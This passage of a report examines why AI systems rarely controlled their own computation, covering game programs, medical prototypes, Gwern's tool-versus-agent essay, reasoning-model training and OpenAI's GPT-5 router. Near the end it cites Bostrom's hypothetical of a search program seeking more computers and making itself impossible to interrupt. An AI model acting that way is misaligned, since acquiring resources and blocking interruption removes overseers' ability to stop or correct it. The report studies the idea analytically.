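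The Office Assistant eventually failed. Microsoft turned it off by default in Office XP in 2001 and removed it from Office 2007. But the version Microsoft released in 1997 already lacked a controller for its own computation, so its later unpopularity can't explain why the controller was missing. The failure of applications explains what happened to a few prototypes, but it is the weakest of the five explanations.

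### What the pioneers said later

Gu (2021) wrote in *Distributional Metareasoning for Heuristic Search* that few practical search algorithms did metareasoning, despite the subject's long history. None of the field's founders seems to have published a full account of why so few products used explicit controllers. In later papers, they gave brief judgements about the obstacles, but they disagreed.

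Horvitz remained optimistic. *Computational rationality* (Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum, 2015) lists applications of metareasoning in probabilistic inference, theorem proving, search and planning. The three describe the emergency-medicine program as a system built to study the idea. They also present IBM's Watson, Google's self-driving car and an automated secretary at Microsoft Research as systems that must ration their computation, but don't show that any of these systems estimated the value of computation while running. They admit that a unifying theory is "mostly a promise for the future" but consider it worth pursuing.

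Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Gershman and colleagues count both decisions made at run time and policies worked out offline as metareasoning. By that standard, a chess program with well-tuned time rules could be a success for the field, although this report gives it only a partial grade.

By the 1990s, according to Schut and Wooldridge, Russell had changed his goal and was arguing that designers should look for the program that performs best on a given machine rather than for the best choice of each computation. This approach is called *bounded optimality*. Under it, designers should choose a program with a fixed time limit over one with a controller if the first performs better. Schut and Wooldridge objected that searching for the best program could produce one that works without anyone knowing how. They also noted that researchers had applied the approach only to problems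 made up of separate episodes, such as sorting mail.

Zilberstein, who worked with Russell on anytime algorithms, emphasised the work of preparing a controller, while Horvitz's co-authored papers also emphasise the work it does at run time. Horvitz and Breese warned early on that it is sometimes best to do little or no metareasoning. Lin and colleagues, including Horvitz, later called optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical", partly because of the endless regress that Horvitz had recognised in 1987, but they went on to build an approximate controller.

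These two complaints are compatible. A designer can do most of the work beforehand, which requires data, or leave it until run time, which requires computation. Callaway and colleagues concluded in 2018 that nobody had yet found an accurate method that also scaled to large problems in general.

Cox and Raja were more hopeful, describing a "renewed interest" in metareasoning in the twenty-first century. They also warned that controlling computation could interfere with a system's actions, so designers needed to identify which decisions were worth controlling.

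All these judgements come from people who study metareasoning, often in papers that introduce a new method. Someone proposing a controller that needs no offline preparation has a reason to stress how burdensome that preparation was. Accounts from engineers who considered a controller for a product and rejected it would be better evidence, but they are hard to find.

### Missing cases and overlapping causes

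A single published case would suggest about twenty companies with a deployed controller if one in twenty described theirs publicly, but only about two if half did. Nobody knows the true fraction, so Taobao's system could be a rare exception or one of many.

The published record also underrepresents failures. An academic whose controller does no better than a fixed limit may not write a paper about it, and a company that abandons an experiment has even less reason to. The published gains are therefore probably too high, which would make the case for small gains look weaker than it is. Controllers were also probably less rare than they appear, because the published count of deployed systems is likely too low.

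The explanations also overlap. Suppose a controller saves a tenth of the time on a ten-second calculation, or one second. On a computer a hundred times faster, it saves a hundredth of a second, and the designer may decide that it isn't worth having. That decision can be explained equally well by saying that computers became faster or that the controller gained too little. Similarly, if a designer rejects a controller that needs months of measurements, both the amount of work and the size of the gain explain the decision, because the same gain might have justified a day's work.

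The lack of a controller therefore shows only that the designer either didn't think one was worthwhile or never considered it. Many programmers may not have known about metareasoning. Engineers at Taobao arrived at a similar method without citing the field, which suggests that unfamiliarity didn't always prevent adoption, but one company is too little evidence to tell how often unfamiliarity did prevent it.

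### The likeliest explanation in each field

Across all the cases, the best explanation is that metareasoning improved little on simple rules, followed by the fact that the knowledge it needed was hard to get. Cheap computing ranks third as a direct explanation, though it may also have made the gains smaller. Predictability matters mainly in certified systems. The ranking varies by field, and the evidence is much better in some fields than in others.

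| Field | Likeliest explanation | Next likeliest | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Othello and Go | Little gain over tuned rules once the controller's own time counts | Effort of deriving estimates for each game | Moderate |
| Pathology advice | Computing was never scarce | None needed | Fairly strong |
| Emergency medicine | Utilities and profiles were hard to get | Faster exact methods reduced the gain | Weak: one main prototype |
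| Compilers and solvers | Simple counters and restart rules were good enough | Effort of building and maintaining predictions | Weak: few direct comparisons |
| Spacecraft | Need for predictable, checkable software | Difficulty of pricing an observation against computing time | Weak: no known test of a controller in flight |
| Large online services | No general explanation, since at least one adopted a controller | Secrecy may hide others | Very weak |

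The ranking for spacecraft is the least certain of those that name a cause. Mission designers clearly cared about predictability, but they also had few chances to measure how much a controller would help. When a planner has to wait for the next observation anyway, stopping it earlier helps only if another program needs the processor or the saved power is useful.

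## What does the record imply about economic pressure toward self-directing computation?

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that programs that choose their own computations will outperform programs that don't. The essay, first published in 2016, was a reply to Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that advanced AI could be kept safe by working like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. Such a system is a *tool AI*, while an *agent AI* takes actions itself. Gwern expects agents to outcompete tools in the market, partly because choosing their own computations will also make them better at thinking.

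If he is right, the rarity of explicit controllers before 2023 needs explaining, because companies had more than three decades to profit from them.

### The case for choosing what to compute

Gwern's economic argument is that requiring people to approve a system's actions limits its speed. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can at most double the system's speed, while a competitor that removes the person doesn't have this limit.

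His technical argument is that the methods that teach a program to act in the world can also teach it which parts of its input to examine, how long to compute, and which data to learn from. He gives a short proof that this freedom can't make a program perform worse. An agent can match any tool by choosing not to act, and it does better whenever acting helps. By the same reasoning, a program that can stop early can do at least as well as one that can't, because it can always run to the usual limit.

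Gwern points out that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless. The proof also leaves out the time spent choosing, which matters a lot when the choice is about computation. When every delivery route was alike, a controller that took more than half a second to decide would do worse than a fixed limit, even though it could pick the same stopping time.

The evidence he takes from statistics is stronger. A medical trial that checks its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients a trial of fixed size would need. Queues provide another example. If customers compare two randomly chosen queues and join the shorter one, the longest expected delay is much lower than if they each join a queue at random. Comparing three or more adds little, so this example supports a crude rule at least as well as a sophisticated controller.

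Gwern predicts that image-recognition networks with adaptive computation will be faster than equally accurate networks that do a fixed amount of computation. He concedes that adaptive systems are harder to implement, can take much more computing to train, and need more data because they are more flexible. He still expects their advantage to grow as hardware and datasets get bigger and tasks become more valuable.

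### Three separate claims

A prediction about economic pressure can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs.

| Claim | Evidence from before 2023 |
|---|---|
| Adapting computation to the case can improve results | Good, where cases vary and the program can tell them apart early |
| Companies will pay for adaptation | Mixed: they did in games, compilers and advertising, but not where computing was a small part of the job |
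| Adaptation has to come from a controller that estimates value at run time | Poor: most successful systems used rules that engineers had tuned beforehand |

Gwern's point about bottlenecks explains much of the mixed evidence on whether self-directing computation was worthwhile. If a pathologist spends five minutes on an examination and the program computes for one second, halving the computation shortens the whole job by less than 0.2 per cent, which is too little for a competitor to win customers with. But in a timed game of Go, the search takes up nearly all the time, and programmers put a lot of effort into allocating that time well.

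Gwern's essay is easy to misread as claiming that adaptation requires a run-time controller. Most of his examples are networks that learn during training how to behave, so they would count as compiled policies. He also cites a proposal by Google's Jeff Dean to use learning wherever programmers rely on a rule of thumb or leave a setting for users to adjust, for example in compilers and operating systems. A network trained to choose compiler settings would replace a hand-tuned policy with a learned one, and it wouldn't need to estimate the value of a computation while running.

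The shortage of explicit controllers is therefore weak evidence against Gwern's argument. Stockfish's time rules and HotSpot's counters may be responses to the same pressure that the pioneers of metareasoning had in mind, with much less overhead.

This reply becomes untestable if every tuned rule counts as a response to economic pressure. A fair test would look for systems where computing was scarce and cases varied a lot, but designers still gave every case the same amount of computation. Alibaba's old advertising system worked this way until 2020, so even a large company with an obvious incentive could go for some time without varying computation by case.

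### Two computing bills

Another reply is that the returns were too small until computing bills grew. Suppose a hospital buys a $10,000 workstation and keeps it for three years, so each minute costs about 0.6 cents whether or not anyone uses the machine. Doctors run 10,000 consultations a year, each taking a minute of computing. A controller that halves this time saves 5,000 minutes a year, worth about $32.

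If an online company spends $1 billion a year on *inference* (running trained models for its users), a controller that cuts the bill by 10 per cent saves $100 million a year.

| | Hospital workstation | Online service |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly computing bill | About $3,300 | $1 billion |
| Yearly saving | About $32 | $100 million |
| Engineering time the saving would buy at $100 an hour | 19 minutes | 1 million hours |

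Even $32 overstates the hospital's saving, because the consultations occupy the workstation for only 2 per cent of the year and the hospital can't sell the spare minutes. The online company can use the time it saves to rent fewer machines or serve more customers with the ones it has.

A software vendor could spread the work of building a controller over many customers. With 200 workstations, the yearly saving is about $6,300, which would pay for 63 hours of an engineer's time. That might be enough to write a simple rule, but probably not to spend months measuring performance profiles.

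The size of the bill also affects which kind of control is worth building. Suppose a tuned rule would save the online company 9 per cent and an explicit controller would save 10. The extra 1 per cent would be worth $10 million a year, while a similar refinement on the workstation would be worth a few dollars at most. So as bills grow, companies will probably adopt tuned rules first, and explicit controllers later if the extra savings exceed the cost of running them. Taobao's controller fits this pattern, but one case isn't enough to confirm it.

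Saved machine time is often the smallest part of the return. If the doctors wait while the workstation computes, halving the delay saves them 83 hours a year, worth $8,300 at $100 an hour. In an emergency, the return is faster treatment. For the patient in respiratory failure whose prospects worsened by 333 micromorts a second, a half-minute delay costs about a third of a cent in workstation time but is equivalent to an added 1 per cent risk of death.

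Low computing costs therefore don't explain why hospitals had nothing like Protos. A hospital would have had good reason to pay for a controller that reliably got patients treated half a minute sooner. But a faster computer or a better exact method could provide the same benefit without anyone having to estimate utilities.

### Adaptive neural networks before 2023

Most neural networks before 2023 did the same amount of work on every input of the same size. A photograph of an empty sky went through as many layers as one of a crowded street. Researchers tried to change this with *early-exit* networks, which have extra classifiers partway through. If one of these makes a prediction with high enough confidence, the network outputs that prediction and skips the remaining layers.

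Suppose 60 per cent of images can exit the network after a quarter of its layers, and the rest need all of them. The average image then needs 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55 of the full computation. This saves 45 per cent of the computation, minus what the extra classifiers use.

In 2016 Alex Graves of DeepMind published a more flexible method called *adaptive computation time*. It let recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, take several steps on each item and learn in training when to move on. These networks did far better than ordinary recurrent networks on artificial tasks such as adding numbers and sorting. Adaptation made little difference to accuracy in predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, although the networks spent more steps where prediction was hard, such as at the gaps between words.

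Graves had to add a penalty for each step of computation, and his results were sensitive to its size. Protos needed the same kind of penalty. Gwern explains that a penalty is necessary because a network trained only to avoid errors will compute for as long as it can on every problem. He adds that the right penalty depends on the price of processors and on how much people value the results.

Laboratory results before 2023 gave Gwern's technical prediction some support. The evidence that companies acted on it is much weaker. Gwern lists about 20 papers on adaptive computation, nearly all from 2016 to 2021, but these are evidence of research rather than use. The best-known networks of the period, such as ResNet for images and BERT and GPT-3 for text, passed every input through a fixed number of layers. Some companies may have used early exits in products without saying so.

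One practical obstacle is that graphics processors work efficiently by handling many inputs together. Suppose a processor takes 32 images at a time and 90 per cent of images can exit early. The chance that all 32 can do so is 0.9³², or about 3 per cent. In the other 97 per cent of batches, at least one image has to go through every layer, and the images that could exit early save no computation unless the software replaces them with new ones. Gwern conceded this sort of implementation difficulty.

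Engineers also had a simple alternative to adaptive networks, which was to train a smaller network to imitate a large one and use it for every input. DistilBERT, which the company Hugging Face released in 2019, was 60 per cent faster than BERT and kept about 97 per cent of its performance on a set of language tests. It made no decisions about its own computation, so engineers had no controller to build or tune.

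Gwern's broader prediction, that networks would benefit from choosing what to concentrate on, was much more accurate. He counts *attention* as a choice of this kind. Attention gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for the answer, and by 2022 nearly all leading language models depended on it. But a standard language model calculates a weight for every earlier word, however small, so attention changes what influences the answer without changing how much work the network does.

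*Mixture-of-experts* networks come closer to directing their own computation. For each word, a small part of the network picks a few of many subnetworks, called experts, to run. Microsoft began using such models in its Translator service in 2022, so learned selection of computations had reached a commercial product before ChatGPT. The number of experts per word is usually fixed, though, and the selection is another compiled policy that doesn't compare an expert's benefit with the computing it needs.

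### Specialised services and static models

Eric Drexler, who studied the future of AI at Oxford, argues in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency, according to Gwern's summary. Drexler describes many AI services, each doing a limited task. Together they could do almost anything a general agent could, including developing new services, without any one system pursuing its own goals across all of them.

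Drexler's model readily allows self-directing computation. A service that checks card payments for fraud might spend 10 milliseconds on an ordinary payment and 200 on a suspicious one. It would manage its own computing time while still only checking payments. The pressure to save computing could therefore be as strong as Gwern believes and still produce Drexler's services rather than general agents.

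Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, has a different argument for specialisation. He says that training a model to predict a fixed body of data is a very efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence, and he compared such a model to a forklift. By his account, this kind of training took 99.9 per cent of the computing for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and a light addition turned the result into a useful chatbot. He accepts that people will build useful agents, and he doesn't insist that a human approve everything they do.

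That proportion is out of date, because developers have since put much more computing into reinforcement learning. Barak's division of labour may still be a good description of how control will work, and the game-playing programs with a learned gate divided the work the same way. His argument is also about training, and a model that has learned everything from fixed data can still adapt its computation when people use it.

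### Reasoning models

Language models are a better test of the economic prediction than anything before 2023, because they are expensive to run and their users ask everything from trivial questions to very hard ones. A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each *token* it writes, usually a word or part of one, uses computing power and makes the user wait longer, so deciding how long the model should reason means deciding how much to compute.

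De Sabbata and colleagues used the value of computation to train this decision in 2024. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, set out the reward that the model received for a piece of reasoning:

reward = log(probability of the right answer with the reasoning ÷ probability without it) − price per token × number of tokens

Suppose the penalty is 0.001 per token, so 200 tokens of reasoning reduce the reward by 0.20. On a hard question, that reasoning raises the probability of the right answer from 0.50 to 0.90. The natural logarithm of the ratio between those probabilities is 0.59, so the reward is 0.39. On an easy question, the probability rises only from 0.95 to 0.99, so the logarithm is 0.04 and the reward is −0.16. A model trained this way learns to reason at length about hard questions and briefly about easy ones. De Sabbata and colleagues reported that their models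 wrote 20 to 37 per cent fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

The formula resembles the one Horvitz, Russell and Wefald used, but it applies only during training. Calculating the reward requires the right answer, which isn't available when someone asks the model a new question. In use, the model's behavior comes from what it learned from past rewards, so it also follows a compiled policy.

Oh and Gobet think that many current systems start writing an answer without first judging how hard the problem is or which approach suits it, and check the answer only afterwards. A model that commits to a poor approach seldom recovers, and they cite an estimate that this lowers accuracy by about 20 per cent. They propose a separate monitoring stage before the model starts to write. They haven't tested it, so it is unknown whether the stage would be worth the computing time.

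Ordinary users now have access to models that vary how long they think. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, used light reasoning on tougher questions even in its fast version, while the slower version adapted its thinking time more precisely than before. OpenAI doesn't explain the mechanism there, which could be a learned habit or an estimate made at run time.

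### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI had already tried something closer to a separate controller. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT included a router that sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower reasoning model. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article on the launch, reports that the choice depended on the type and complexity of the question, the tools required, and any explicit request to think hard. The router also learned from users' behaviour. OpenAI did not disclose the router's design, so outsiders can't tell whether it weighed the benefit of reasoning against the computation required.

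Users complained almost immediately. The Decoder reported that some found the routing opaque and suspected OpenAI of using it to send demanding questions to cheaper models, and that OpenAI soon let people choose a model again. OpenAI also said it had fixed faults in the routing, according to Fortune (2025). One software founder told the magazine that routing felt like magic when it worked and broken when it didn't.

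The router seems to have increased the use of expensive models overall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said shortly after the launch that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers. If a reasoned answer takes, say, 20 times as much computing as a quick one, raising the share of reasoned answers from 1 to 7 per cent almost doubles the average computing per answer. Allocating computing better can raise a company's bill if many questions were getting too little of it.

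In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for users of the free plan and the low-priced Go plan, who would then get the fast model unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that the change was "to maximize choice", and told WIRED that feedback showed these users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* repeats the statement to WIRED and also cites an unnamed source, who said that reasoning models could take minutes to answer and that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. The Decoder adds that sending more questions to expensive models was costly for OpenAI.

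These explanations are compatible, and none of them implies that the router was bad at recognising hard questions. If the unnamed source is right, the problem was how long users had to wait. A better answer for a free user earns little immediate revenue, while a long delay may drive that user away. OpenAI's router may also have been harder to tune because the company had no measure as convenient as Taobao's revenue.

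The withdrawal was only partial. Paying Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router, and OpenAI said that it might bring the feature back for free users once the technology improved. Since then, however, OpenAI has given users more of the decision:

- **March 2026:** Automatic switching between the fast and reasoning models became a setting that users could turn on or off.
- **August 2026:** Plus and Pro users got a slider for how much thought goes into an answer, and free users got a button marked "Think".
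- **October 2026:** GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT with a choice of reasoning levels from Instant to Extra High.

When the slider arrived, a single model also began handling both quick and deeper answers for paying users, as OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains. This reduced the need for a router to choose between models. The user sets the level of effort, but training can still affect how much the model writes at that level.

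OpenAI's engineers also make part of the decision. In January 2026, they lowered the standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 after seeing that users preferred faster responses, and they lowered it slightly again in February. OpenAI says it runs experiments to balance answer quality against speed and tunes each model separately. Stockfish's developers tune its time rules in much the same way.

GPT-6 can also reduce the harm from waiting by starting its answer while it is still thinking or using tools, then adding to it as it finds more. As with an anytime algorithm, deciding exactly when to stop matters less when a useful answer is available early.

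The router's history counts against the idea that competition always moves control of computation from people to machines. It better fits the weaker prediction that companies will use whatever mix of learned behavior, tuned defaults and user settings makes the most attractive product. But OpenAI is only one company, and because it changed its models, prices and menus over the same period, the router's own effect is hard to isolate.

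### Choosing computations and acting in the world

A system can control its own computation without having much power over anything else, and people have already built systems like this.

| | Gives information or does internal work | Acts without approval of each step |
|---|---|---|
| Computation fixed or set by a simple rule | Intellipath | Aircraft flight control, Perseverance's self-driving |
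| Adapts its computation to the case | SATzilla, Jikes RVM | Pac-Man program with a learned gate |

How a program manages its computing time can be a misleading guide to its power over the outside world. Flight-control software runs on a fixed timetable but moves an aircraft's control surfaces many times a second, while SATzilla chooses carefully among solvers but can only report a solution.

OpenAI treats thinking time and permission to act as separate settings, so a user can choose how long ChatGPT thinks without also letting it act. ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, asks for confirmation before a consequential step such as a payment, even when it has more time to think.

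Economic forecasts about agents often concern something other than self-directing computation. Sytsma (2025), in the RAND study *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares a world of AI tools with a world of AI agents and cites Gwern's essay. In his simulations from 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points faster per year on average. An agent in his model is a system that can replace a human worker and be copied. Tools can only make people more productive, so human population growth limits the economy with tools but not the one with agents.

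Sytsma presents the result as an upper bound that assumes the agents are safe and work well. If the true value is close to that bound, companies have a strong incentive to build autonomous workers. But the model gives the same result whether or not those workers choose how long to think.

Gwern would object to drawing a sharp line here. He argues that there are many layers between the core of an algorithm and the outside world, and that a system can do more as it learns to control more of them. His example is Google Maps, which he suggests may be an agent with a hidden goal, even though it looks like a pure tool. Google tests changes on its users to increase traffic and revenue, and the drivers who follow its directions alter the roads it describes. If it is an agent, its commercial setting and its effect on drivers made it one. Gwern doesn't say that it controls its own computation.

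The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a more direct connection in a passage that Gwern quotes from the book *Superintelligence*. Software that searches for solutions in a sophisticated way might also plan the search itself, including how best to use its computing resources. It might then discover that the search would go better with more computers and with nobody able to interrupt it, so a decision about computation would become a plan to act in the world.

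A system would acquire more computers for itself only if it had a way to get them and could work out that they would help. The controllers deployed before 2023 had neither ability. Taobao's, for example, could choose only how many advertisements to score.
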